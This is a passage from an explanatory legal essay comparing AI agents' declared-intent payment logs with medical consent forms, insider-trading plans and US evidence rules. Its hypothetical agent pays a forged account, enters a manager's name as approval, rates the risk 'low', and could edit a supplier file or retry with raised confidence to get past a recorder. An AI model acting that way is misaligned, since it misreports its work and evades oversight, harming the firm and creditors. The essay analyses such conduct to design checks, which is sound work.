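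The Texas rule also gives doctors a reason to disclose only the listed risks. After *Earle v. Ratliff*, a surgeon who discloses the panel's six risks gains no further protection against a disclosure claim by mentioning a seventh. *Informed Consent*, the Texas Medical Association's guidance for doctors, explains proper disclosure under the heading "Legal Presumptions Favoring Physicians".

It is harder to show that the presumptions caused the problem. Forms are also long and legalistic in Poland and in international drug trials, where American state statutes are unlikely to be the reason. A general fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. Some of these laws also require more information than doctors might otherwise give. Cunningham's release, which named no risks, would not qualify for the presumption in Washington or Texas. The Iowa Legislature's *Consent in writing* requires a form to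 list any known risk of death, brain damage, paralysis, loss of an organ or limb, or disfiguring scars, with the probability of each where doctors can reasonably determine it. Texas amended its law in 2025 to require at least one panel member to have a background in health literacy.

The UK Supreme Court considered the objection that a stricter duty would encourage defensive practice and more litigation. It replied that patients who know the outcome is uncertain, and take responsibility for the choice, may be less likely to sue, but it cited no figures for this prediction. The 14-page form is better evidence that a form can be both protective and clear, because a university ethics board reviewed it for compliance with the regulations and readers still understood it better.

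### Comparing a consent form with an agent's approval

Suppose a legislature created a similar presumption for logged approvals, and Okafor had approved the Lindqvist payment on a screen that showed only the agent's declaration, including its "low" risk rating.

Outsiders can review and test a medical consent form because a hospital or state panel writes it in advance. Nobody can do that with an agent's declaration, which the agent writes anew for each act. A company could still decide in advance what part of the screen must show, as the Texas panel does for surgery. For any payment to a new account, it could require ordinary software to display the old account number, the new one and whether anyone had telephoned the supplier. Those facts are material under the *Canterbury* test because a reasonable finance manager would want them before deciding. A risk rating of "low" can't replace them,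 just as a percentage alone can't settle whether a surgical risk matters.

The patient or someone acting for her signs a consent form, and Texas also requires a witness. In record AP-20931, the agent entered Okafor's name. A surgeon who wrote a patient's name on a form would be committing forgery, which is one of the few things that defeat the Texas presumption. Okafor did give approval, but too early for it to cover the new account. Timing was also the problem in Canterbury's case, where his mother signed the form too late.

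Under a rule like Washington's, a screen that described the payment and its serious risks would require Okafor's side to show that she was uninformed. The screen in this example probably wouldn't have that effect, since it didn't mention the risk of fraud. Under a rule like Florida's, the company that sold the agent would first have to prove that the screen gave a reasonable manager a general understanding of the payment. The court wouldn't presume under either rule that the agent had done its job well. Canterbury separately claimed that Spence had operated carelessly, and the D.C. Circuit held that a jury should hear that claim too.

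Under Washington's rule, Okafor could rebut the presumption with any relevant evidence, including a stored copy of the screen. Under a rule like Texas's, she could rebut it by proving that someone had stolen her password, but not by proving that the screen had omitted a warning that isn't on the official list. Approval fatigue wouldn't rebut it either, since a tired manager still has the legal capacity to sign. A rule this strict is only as fair as its list, and nobody has decades of experience with how agents' payments go wrong to draw on when writing one.

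The D.C. Circuit based the duty to disclose partly on how heavily patients depend on their doctors for information. Okafor would be less dependent than a patient because she could have telephoned Lindqvist herself, which is a reason to hold her to her approval more firmly. But someone supervising an agent may approve dozens of requests in a day, compared with the handful of consent forms a patient may sign in her life.

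The comparison fails most seriously over who bears the risk. A patient has the right to accept a danger to her own body. Okafor was approving a payment owed to Lindqvist, and she had no power to give up Lindqvist's claim to it. A presumption based on her approval might be fair in a dispute between Harrow & Pike and the company that sold the agent, because both took part in the arrangement. The same presumption would be unfair to an outsider who never saw the screen. The drivers who arrived to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion had approved nothing, and Crane could not have accepted the risk for them by clicking a button.

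## Declared trades and trading plans

An executive who files a plan to sell shares declares what she will do herself. Her plan is closer to an agent's declaration than a patient's consent form is, because the patient agrees to something that another person will do. Such trading plans are meant to guard against insider trading, which roughly means buying or selling a company's shares while aware of important information that the company hasn't published. Investment firms also make their staff declare personal trades in advance, but these declarations have much weaker legal effect.

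### Asking permission to trade

Many investment firms require employees to get permission, called pre-clearance, before they trade for themselves. Suppose Marlow, an analyst at a fund manager, wants to buy 200 shares in a chip maker. She submits a request that names the company, the number of shares and her broker, and states that she has no inside information. A compliance officer checks whether the firm's funds are about to trade the same shares, and whether the chip maker is on a list of companies that staff may not trade. If there is no problem, the officer approves the purchase for a short window, often a day or two, because the answers may soon change. Marlow's broker later sends the firm her account statement, and compliance staff compare it with the approval.

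American rules require only part of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has one rule for investment funds, 17j-1, and another for registered investment advisers, 204A-1. Both require a code of ethics under which "access persons", roughly those who can see or influence clients' trades, report their own holdings and trades. Under Rule 17j-1, they must submit their first list of holdings within ten days of becoming access persons and report trades within 30 days after each quarter ends, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Ethics Rule to Guard Against Fund Insider Shenanigans*.

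Advance approval is mandatory only for shares in an initial public offering or a private placement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets this rule for advisers, and the IDC, a body for fund directors, explains the rule for funds. A firm that makes Marlow ask for approval to trade ordinary listed shares goes further than the rules require, as many firms do, according to the software vendor StratiFi. The statement about inside information and the short window are usually the firm's own additions too.

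The broker's statement is the most reliable part of the process because Marlow doesn't write it. Under Rule 204A-1, a firm can accept it in place of her own trade report. It would show a purchase she never asked to make, or a purchase of 2,000 shares when she had asked to buy 200, but not a trade through an account the firm doesn't know about, or whether she told the truth about having no inside information.

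The compliance officer can't check that either. If a friend at the chip maker has told Marlow about a takeover, the officer will find nothing on any list and will approve the trade. The approval won't protect Marlow. The test under Rule 10b5-1, set out in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, is whether she was aware of the information when she traded, and the rule makes no exception for trades her employer approved. Her false statement could even help a prosecutor show that she knew the information was important.

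### A plan that works as a defence

Senior executives have inside information so often that a strict ban on trading with it would leave them few chances to sell their own shares. Since 2000, Rule 10b5-1 has let them use a written trading plan as a defence against insider trading claims. An executive who adopts a plan while she has no inside information can sell under it later, even if she has inside information by then.

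The plan must either fix the amount, price and date of each trade, contain a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them, or leave the executive no later influence over how, when or whether to trade. The trade must follow the plan. If she changes the amount, price or timing, or makes an offsetting trade elsewhere, she loses the defence.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example of a trading plan from 2006. Greg Meland, chairman of the technology company Datalink, planned to sell up to 120,000 shares over a year. His broker could sell up to 30,000 shares a month, only during the first ten business days and for at least three dollars a share. Anyone with the plan and the broker's records could check each sale against it.

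The rule largely avoids having to find out why someone traded. When proposing it, the SEC doubted that a person with inside information could set it aside while deciding to trade, and quoted a court's remark that "material information cannot lay idle in the human brain". The SEC therefore based the test on what the trader knew and when she committed to the trade. The defence doesn't depend on whether an executive planned a sale to buy a house or because she had lost faith in the company's strategy.

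An executive who uses a trading plan as a defence must prove that she made the plan before she had the inside information and that the trade followed the plan. In Washington state, by contrast, a patient who signed a consent form must prove that she was uninformed.

### How executives abused the plans

Plans quickly became popular and, according to Sen, accounted for about 45% of all sale transactions by top management by 2006. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under plans tended to follow good company performance and precede bad performance. Executives who used plans did better from this timing than colleagues who traded without them. A substantial share of a random sample of new plans began shortly before bad news, and early cancellations tended to come before good news.

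Larcker and colleagues had better data, from scanned copies of paper filings that they bought. The filings covered 20,595 plans between 2016 and 2020, with $105.3 billion of sales. For each plan, they compared the company's share price over the six months after the first sale with prices in its industry. If the share price fell relative to the industry, the executive had avoided a loss by selling.

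| Type of plan | Later return compared with the industry |
|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adoption | −2.5% |
| First sale after 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| First sale after more than 60 days | No sign of avoided losses |
| Single sale, after a short delay | −4% |
| Several sales, the first within 30 days | −1% |
| First sale before that quarter's results | −2% to −3% |

About 39% of the trading plans began selling within 60 days of adoption, and 1% began on the day of adoption. Almost half covered a single sale. Those plans tended to avoid losses however long after adoption the sale took place, so a waiting period alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

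The averages don't show who cheated. If one plan in 16 was abused and avoided a 40% fall, and the rest avoided nothing, the average would still be 2.5%. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude any particular sale was improper. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), however, found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them, so the rule may have restrained executives even while some exploited it.

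An executive could also profit from an honest plan by cancelling it. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at 50 dollars, and a trial will send them to 70 or 30 with equal probability. Before she knows the results, its research director sets up a plan to sell 10,000 shares just before they are announced. She then learns them early. If the trial failed, she lets the sale go ahead at 50. If it succeeded, she cancels, waits for the announcement and sells at 70. She gets 60 dollars a share on average, compared with 50 under a plan she couldn't cancel, so the right to cancel is worth 100,000 dollars to her. She never made a false statement, and deciding not to sell wasn't an offence because the law against insider trading covers purchases and sales. SEC guidance at the time expressly allowed such cancellations.

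Companies also have discretion over the news they release. *Insider Trading and Strategic Disclosure*, a 2020 preprint, found that companies disproportionately released good news on days when executives were selling under trading plans, and that prices fell back after heavy selling on those days. An executive with influence over announcements can therefore follow a fixed plan exactly and still get a better price.

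Outsiders found much of this hard to detect because the records were poor. Executives had to report their sales within two business days, but didn't have to mention that a sale was made under a plan. The form that gave a plan's adoption date covered only restricted shares, and 99% of filers sent it on paper. The SEC kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days.

### The 2022 amendments

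In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions for the defence:

- **Waiting period:** directors and officers can't trade until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company publishes results for that quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days.
- **Certification:** directors and officers must state in the plan that they have no inside information and are adopting it in good faith.
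- **Continuing good faith:** people with plans must act in good faith for as long as the plan runs, as well as on the day they adopt it.
- **Overlapping plans:** a person can't normally have two plans for the same company's shares at once, which makes it harder to set up several and keep the most profitable.
- **Single trades:** a person can adopt only one single-trade plan in 12 months.

Any change to the amount, price or timing of trades in a plan now counts as a new plan, so the waiting period starts again. Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans, and a checkbox on the report due within two business days of a sale shows whether the sale was made under a plan.

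*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) compares 174,634 sales by directors and officers from before and after the amendment. Among sales under trading plans, the share made within 90 days of adopting the plan fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, and some of those remaining sales were under old plans exempt from the new rule. Many executives now sell just after day 90. More importantly, plan sales became less likely to precede a fall in the share price or disappointing results.

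Prices also improved after sales outside plans, perhaps because of wider deterrence, but they improved more after sales under plans. Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan cut back on plan sales without selling more outside plans to compensate. Their remaining sales outside plans still showed signs of opportunism. Kim and colleagues also found a possible drawback, since share prices became somewhat less efficient at companies where executives had relied on short delays.

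The amendments didn't end selective cancellation. Share prices still tended to rise after executives ended their plans early. Kim and colleagues had no comparable sample from before the amendments, so they couldn't tell whether the practice had become less common. They suggest that faster disclosure might help, since companies disclose a cancellation only in their next quarterly or annual report.

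### The Peizer prosecution

Terren Peizer was chief executive and chairman of Ontrak, a health care company. In May 2021, soon after learning that relations with its largest customer were deteriorating, he adopted a plan to sell Ontrak shares. He adopted another in August, minutes after the company's chief negotiator told him the customer would probably leave. According to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*, he refused any waiting period, despite warnings from two brokers, a senior colleague and lawyers, and began selling the next trading day after adopting each plan. Six days after he adopted the August plan, Ontrak announced that the customer had left, and its shares fell by more than 44%.

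Peizer's lawyers argued that he had disclosed his plans to Ontrak and that its insider trading compliance officer had approved them, according to Troutman (2025). In a statement quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024), they also said his managers had told him there was no inside information. A jury convicted him anyway in June 2024. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave the approval. The judge upheld the conviction that October, finding "more than enough evidence" for it (Scharf, 2024, *Ontrak Founder Can't Wipe Novel Insider Trading Verdict*).

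In June 2025 the judge sentenced Peizer to 42 months in prison, fined him $5.25 million and ordered him to forfeit more than $12.7 million. He appealed the same day. He argued that the jury had lacked key instructions on intent, according to the Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025).

His appeal seems never to have been decided, so the first criminal prosecution based entirely on trading plans left no appellate ruling on what intent the government must prove. President Trump's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2026) gave him a full pardon in January 2026, excluding only fines and restitution already paid. In March the trial judge dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture, according to King & Spalding (2026), the firm that defended him. Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) reports that the SEC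 moved to drop its civil case on 7 August.

In *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, Dunshee (2026) considers a repeat of Peizer's case unlikely because the current rule requires a waiting period between adopting a plan and selling under it. Peizer adopted his second plan on 13 August. Under the current rule, he couldn't have sold until November at the earliest, long after the price had fallen.

### The four conditions and an agent

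The history of trading plans suggests that a declaration deserves more trust when time passes between declaring and acting, the person gives up discretion in the meantime, someone else keeps records that the declaration can be checked against, and lying is punished. An AI agent that declares a payment and makes it milliseconds later may meet none of these conditions, although a company can arrange some of them.

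Harrow & Pike's agent declared the Lindqvist payment one second before making it. A longer delay would help only if someone used it to check the payment. An executive's 90-day wait before trading works because the company publishes its results in the meantime and her inside information goes stale, but a payment based on a forged email would still be wrong after 90 days. Harrow & Pike could hold every payment to a new account for a day while someone who hadn't seen the email phoned the supplier. Payments to known accounts could still go out at once.

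The company could also follow the trading plan model more closely by declaring the agent's rule well before any particular payment. Suppose that on 1 October Okafor had signed and timestamped the rule "pay matched invoices only to accounts already on file". The forged email arrived five days later, so it couldn't have influenced the rule, and a payment to account 7719 would clearly have broken it. Such a rule is a mandate backed by a person's authority, and it would be better evidence than anything the agent declared at 09:14. But it would have to be specific. If the rule were "let the agent decide which invoices to pay", the agent would still make the real decision on the morning of the payment, and anyone who could email the agent could influence that decision.

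A recorder that blocks any payment differing from the declared one can remove an agent's discretion more thoroughly than a contract can remove an executive's. But the agent may have discretion elsewhere, much as an executive can follow her trading plan and still influence the news. For example, if the recorder checks account numbers against the supplier's file and the agent can edit that file, the agent can add account 7719 and then declare a payment to an account "on file".

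Another gap in Sato's draft is that an agent can change a refused declaration and try again at once, whereas an executive who changes her trading plan has to restart the waiting period. A similar waiting period for agents would make it pointless to raise their stated confidence right after a refusal, because the second request would wait until a person had time to review it. The log should also keep abandoned declarations, since they may reveal as much as a cancelled trading plan.

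For payments, the easiest condition to meet is having outside records, because the bank keeps them, as Marlow's broker did. But the trading plans show that such records also have to be usable. The paper forms in the reading room were independent of the executives, but few people could compare them with other records before the SEC destroyed them.

Punishment is the part of the trading-plan system that is hardest to apply to AI agents. Deterrence depends on prison as well as fines, as Peizer's case shows. His fine and forfeiture came to about $17.9 million, against avoided losses of about $12.7 million. If money were the only penalty, such a scheme would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 71%. The threat of prison changes that calculation for most people, though a pardon can undo its effect. An agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison. Penalties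 in training are a poor substitute, because the agent may learn to hide its false declarations instead of giving them up. Courts can still penalize the people and companies that deploy it.

A person could sign a certification on the agent's behalf, as directors do for themselves. Okafor could truthfully certify which rules and permissions the agent had on 6 October, but she could certify what it had read by 09:14 only if somebody had kept its inputs. An investigator with those inputs would have an advantage over Peizer's prosecutors, who had to prove what he had been told and when. The inputs would show that the agent had received the email with the new account number but no confirmation by telephone. Under a rule for agents modelled on 10b5-1, the test could be what the agent had received. For example, the rule could forbid payment to a changed account without confirmation, whatever reason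 the agent gave.

### Naming the algorithm

An investigator would also need to know which agent had acted. In financial markets, the European Union regulation MiFIR already requires records of orders on trading venues to include a code for whichever person or algorithm in the trading firm was responsible for the investment decision. The firm must give each algorithm its own code and use it consistently. A regulator who notices a strange burst of orders can then trace them to a particular algorithm, but cannot tell from the code why the algorithm placed them.

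Record AP-20931 has no such field. A useful identifier for Harrow & Pike's agent would specify the model version, standing instructions and available tools, because changing any of these may affect which payments the agent makes. "Accounts payable agent" would be too vague. If the company had switched to a new model in September, an investigator who reran the old one would be testing a different agent from the one that paid the invoice.

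## Getting the record admitted and believed in court

Suppose Harrow & Pike sues the company that sold it the agent, and the case reaches a jury in an American federal court. The seller cites Okafor's name and the "low" rating in record AP-20931, while Harrow & Pike cites the stated reason, which shows the agent accepting new bank details without confirmation.

The judge decides whether the jury may consider the record (admissibility), and the jury decides how far to believe it (weight). Admissibility depends partly on what a party wants to prove. If an agent rated a payment's risk as "low," a judge could let the jury use the record as proof that the agent wrote that rating, but not as proof that the payment was safe.

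### Showing that the record is genuine

Anyone who offers a document as evidence has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the document genuine, so a judge who suspects forgery may still have to let the jury see it. This standard is lower than the one for most other conditions of admissibility, where the judge must be persuaded that the condition is more likely than not met.

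An engineer who runs the recorder could testify that the entry came from it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party could also offer evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of coming to court. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually based on matching hashes. That certificate would prove that the jury has the same file as the company's server, but not that the file was unaltered before someone copied it. Hash chains and outside checkpoints help detect earlier changes.

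The phrase "accurate result" is ambiguous because two systems produced the record. The recorder is accurate if it stored the words it received, but the agent is accurate only if those words were true. An engineer could certify the recorder's accuracy from tests, but would need very different evidence to certify the agent's. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity, not reliability.

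*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay published online by the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions on that rule from January 2020 to April 2026. Judges found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two, and 13 opinions mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate it. Undisputed uses of the rule rarely produce a written opinion, so the study can't show how common they are.

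Two of the cases show how a certificate can fall short. A court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. A court in New York declined to rule in advance that spreadsheets of encrypted messages were admissible, because the certificate didn't show where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Harrow & Pike's certificate should therefore identify the recorder's version, state who or what supplied each field, and describe how the company tested the recorder.

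The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The insurer could probably pass the first step if the model provider's copy of the Lindqvist declaration differed from the company's and the insurer also had evidence that someone had used AI to rewrite the entry.

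This draft would not cover a new reason that an employee typed by hand. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, defended limiting the draft to generative AI, arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true of video, but a hand-typed sentence in a log looks the same as one a model wrote.

A challenger also needs more than a general suspicion of digital records. The draft's explanatory note cites a case in which a trial court excluded a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. An appeals court upheld that decision because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A lawyer who wants to attack record AP-20931 needs some sign that someone altered this log.

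### Why a machine is not a "declarant"

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. A machine is not a person, so its output isn't hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the hearsay rule to a Google Earth image. The defendant claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a satellite image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a marker placed and labelled by a person would have been. It treated possible errors in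 the program as a matter for authentication.

Furman gives a more practical reason to think the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI process.

The agent's declaration would therefore probably face no hearsay objection, even though it reads like a witness's statement and a marker on a map doesn't. The effect on the trial differs for each use:

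- **That the payment was made:** the declaration is weak evidence because it came before the payment. The bank's records are much better.
- **Why the agent made it:** Harrow & Pike can offer the stated reason without an exception to the hearsay rule, but the jury has no witness to question about it.
- **How risky it was:** the seller can offer "low" in the same way. The judge would still have to consider whether the rating amounts to an expert's opinion.
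- **That Okafor approved it:** the agent's entry may repeat something a person communicated, in which case the hearsay rule could apply to that part.

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

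This would make the purpose of each quotation matter more. The words "supplier sent new bank details" would be hearsay if the seller offered them to prove that Lindqvist had sent the details, but not if Harrow & Pike offered them only to show that the agent had written something false. A party offering them to prove the agent's real reason would need a hearsay exception, and the existing exceptions were written for human speakers.

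### Okafor's words inside the record

The last line of record AP-20931 is the agent's text about Okafor. If the agent copied it from a message in which she wrote, "Approved, I checked the details," the record contains her statement inside a machine's output, and a judge would examine her statement separately.

The word "approved" probably isn't hearsay if the seller offers it to show that the employee gave permission, because writing it is how she gave permission. "I checked the details" is different, since its value depends on whether she told the truth. The seller could still use it against Harrow & Pike, because Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party offer statements that the other side's employee made about matters within her job. Harrow & Pike would need a hearsay exception to offer the same sentence in its own favour.

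If the agent invented the approval, no person made a statement that could be hearsay, so an invented approval could meet fewer hearsay objections than a genuine message. But the line is relevant to her consent only if she really gave it, so the judge should require other evidence that she did. The accounting system's record from the week before would be an obvious place to look.

Companies most often use the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), for their own paperwork. It covers a record made at or near the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that person provided, if the business kept the record in the ordinary course and regularly made such records. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared isn't trustworthy. A clerk's note reading "rang Lindqvist, no answer" could qualify if clerks always logged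 such calls.

The agent's own declaration doesn't need the business-records exception under the current definition of hearsay. It might need it under Bellin's definition, and lawyers would then argue about whether an agent can be "someone with knowledge". They would also argue about *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After an accident at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave the railroad a statement and died before trial. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record, because such reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading".

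Companies often adopt declared-intent records with auditors and courts in mind, so the same objection could arise. Harrow & Pike would have a good answer if its recorder allowed or blocked each payment based on the declaration, but a much weaker one if nobody used the declarations until a dispute began.

### The Hillmon letters

American courts have admitted people's declarations of intent for more than a century. In 1879 John Hillmon supposedly died from an accidental gunshot at a camp in Kansas, and his wife claimed $25,000 on his life insurance. The insurers argued that the body belonged to Frederick Walters, who had disappeared at about the same time. They offered letters in which Walters told his sister and his fiancée that he was about to leave Wichita with a man called Hillmon.

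In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), the trial judge excluded Walters's letters. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the letters were evidence of his intention, which made it more likely that he had left and that he had gone with Hillmon. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(3) now contains the hearsay exception for statements of a person's present state of mind, including motive, intent and plan.

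The exception rests largely on two assumptions. A person describing a present plan doesn't have to remember anything, so faulty memory isn't much of a danger. And a person speaking about a current state of mind has had little chance to prepare a lie. The exception also assumes that people know what they intend, though courts rarely need to discuss this.

The assumption about memory holds for only part of the record. "Settle invoice LT-3382 before its due date" is a plan, but "Supplier sent new bank details" is a claim about the past, and Rule 803(3) doesn't let a party use a statement of memory or belief to prove the fact remembered or believed. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Shepard v. United States* (1933), after prosecutors had used a dying woman's statement that her husband had poisoned her. If an accounts clerk had written record AP-20931, the exception would cover the clerk's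 goal, but not the claim about what Lindqvist had sent.

The assumption that a declaration is sincere is harder to apply to an agent. Walters had no reason to expect a court to read his letters, whereas a developer may tell an agent that auditors will read its declarations. The developer may also have rewarded the agent in training for giving convenient reasons, months before the invoice arrived. A declaration made before the payment can't have been invented to explain the loss, and the agent has no personal savings or reputation to protect, but the declaration may still reflect these pressures.

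Faithfulness tests give reasons to doubt that models know their own intentions, and people also misreport why they acted. But a person's statement of a simple plan is usually more reliable than their explanation of why they formed it, and the same is probably true of an agent. In Wang's poker games, agents almost always made the move they declared, even when it didn't follow from their reasoning.

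The inference from a plan to the act, which the Supreme Court approved in *Hillmon*, therefore works well for an agent that declares one payment just before making it. But Harrow & Pike needs that inference least, because the bank can prove the payment. The company wants the record to show why the agent made the payment, and *Hillmon* gives less support for trusting the stated reason.

Walters's letters also served as evidence of what Hillmon had done. When Congress considered Rule 803(3), a House committee wanted to limit the exception to the future conduct of the person speaking, and courts have disagreed about this since. An agent's statement that Okafor approved a payment is also about someone else, and it is about the past, so the case for applying the exception would be even weaker.

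The letters may have been misleading evidence of whose body it was. The law professor Marianne Wesson reinvestigated the case more than a century later and argued, partly by comparing old photographs, that the body was probably Hillmon's.

### Testing a machine that can't take an oath

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the hearsay rule doesn't suit machines, but that courts shouldn't treat every machine's output like a physical object. A jury that accepts a machine's output as true is relying on the machine's credibility, much as it relies on a witness's. The output may be wrong because of a design choice, bad inputs, a malfunction or ambiguous wording, and the machine's inner workings may hide the cause.

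An oath would not address any of these. Roth proposed other safeguards, including access to the machine before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs, reliability requirements and, in some cases, corroboration. Lawyers could also use a machine's inconsistent outputs to attack its credibility, as they do with a witness who has changed his story.

This approach fits an AI agent fairly well. If Harrow & Pike's agent declared a confidence of 0.60 and then, with no new information, 0.80, the insurer could show the jury both entries. If the reasoning trace contained "new account, no confirmation on file" beside a declared risk of "low", the jury should see that too. An expert with access to the agent could also rerun it with the forged email changed, which may be more useful than cross-examination.

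The same access would be hard to get if the seller had retired the model or if a third company owned it. At a hearing on proposed Rule 707, the federal judiciary's main attempt to regulate such evidence, one person asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over training materials or source code in cases involving ChatGPT (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, an expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. A party might try to avoid these requirements by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this.

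The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The version published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony had a person given it. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

During the six-month comment period, the committee held two hearings in January 2026. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the proposal because AI outputs often work like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

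Some opponents of the proposed rule accepted its aim but objected to its approach. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. Testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included the objection that judges would have to adapt standards written for human experts to models and algorithms. Others wanted to require an expert every time, but their critics replied that unbiased validation tests might be enough.

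In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action on Rule 707 and revised it instead. The redraft differs from the August 2025 text in several ways:

- It covers artificial intelligence instead of all machine-generated evidence. The definition is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people.
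- The party offering the evidence ordinarily has to provide an expert who explains how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof.
- That party has to give the other side reasonable notice.

The committee planned to consult outside specialists on the redraft and the deepfake proposal that autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to also ask whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert there to answer questions.

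The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where OpenAI's policy counsel said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The committee also had a survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge. The low figure weakens the case for an urgent rule, though it excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

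Neither rule seems close to taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even if the committee goes ahead, Rule 707 could take effect no earlier than December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

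### Would the redraft cover a declaration?

Harrow & Pike's agent easily meets the redraft's definition of artificial intelligence. The harder part is deciding which of its words would be expert testimony if a person had said them. The likely answers depend on how a party uses the words:

| Part of the record | Offered to show | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | The payment really was low risk | Probably |
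| "Low" | The agent wrote "low" before paying | No |
| "Invoice matches purchase order" | The two documents matched | Probably not |
| The whole stated reason | Why the agent paid | Unclear, perhaps not |

A person rating a payment's fraud risk would normally draw on specialised knowledge, so the rating looks like expert opinion. The seller could reply that an ordinary clerk might call a payment low risk from everyday experience, but this argument is weaker if the seller advertises the agent's ability to detect fraud.

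If the redraft applied, the seller would have trouble getting the rating admitted for its truth. The agent had an unconfirmed email and no record of a telephone call, so its facts may have been insufficient. The seller would also need to show that the agent's "low" ratings were reliable for payments to new accounts. Good performance on thousands of payments to known accounts wouldn't establish this. Under the committee's note, judges should consider whether tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and what records the system keeps or deletes.

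The note also says that judges should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain them, but that an expert could overcome this problem by explaining how developers trained the system and using validation studies to show a low error rate. Calibration data could therefore get an agent's risk rating admitted even if nobody could say how the agent reached it.

The redraft might not cover the agent's stated reason. A clerk who explains why she paid an invoice is giving ordinary testimony about her own motive, so Rule 702 doesn't apply. If a judge treated the agent's explanation the same way, the redraft would set a higher standard for the rating than for the reason, even though the reason is much harder to check than a rating that a company can test against outcomes. A judge could avoid this by reasoning that a claim about what caused a model's output is technical, whoever makes it.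 The committee's text doesn't settle the point.

### What the jury sees

A record that passes these tests may still mislead a jury. Jurors could think a digital signature or the label IDP_COMMITMENT_VERIFIED means that someone checked the agent's reason. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. For a log entry, covering the label or having a witness explain it would often be enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

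The committee's note suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. For a declared-intent record, the judge could be more specific and explain that the recorder confirms the time and the wording, but the agent supplied the reason, the rating and Okafor's name.

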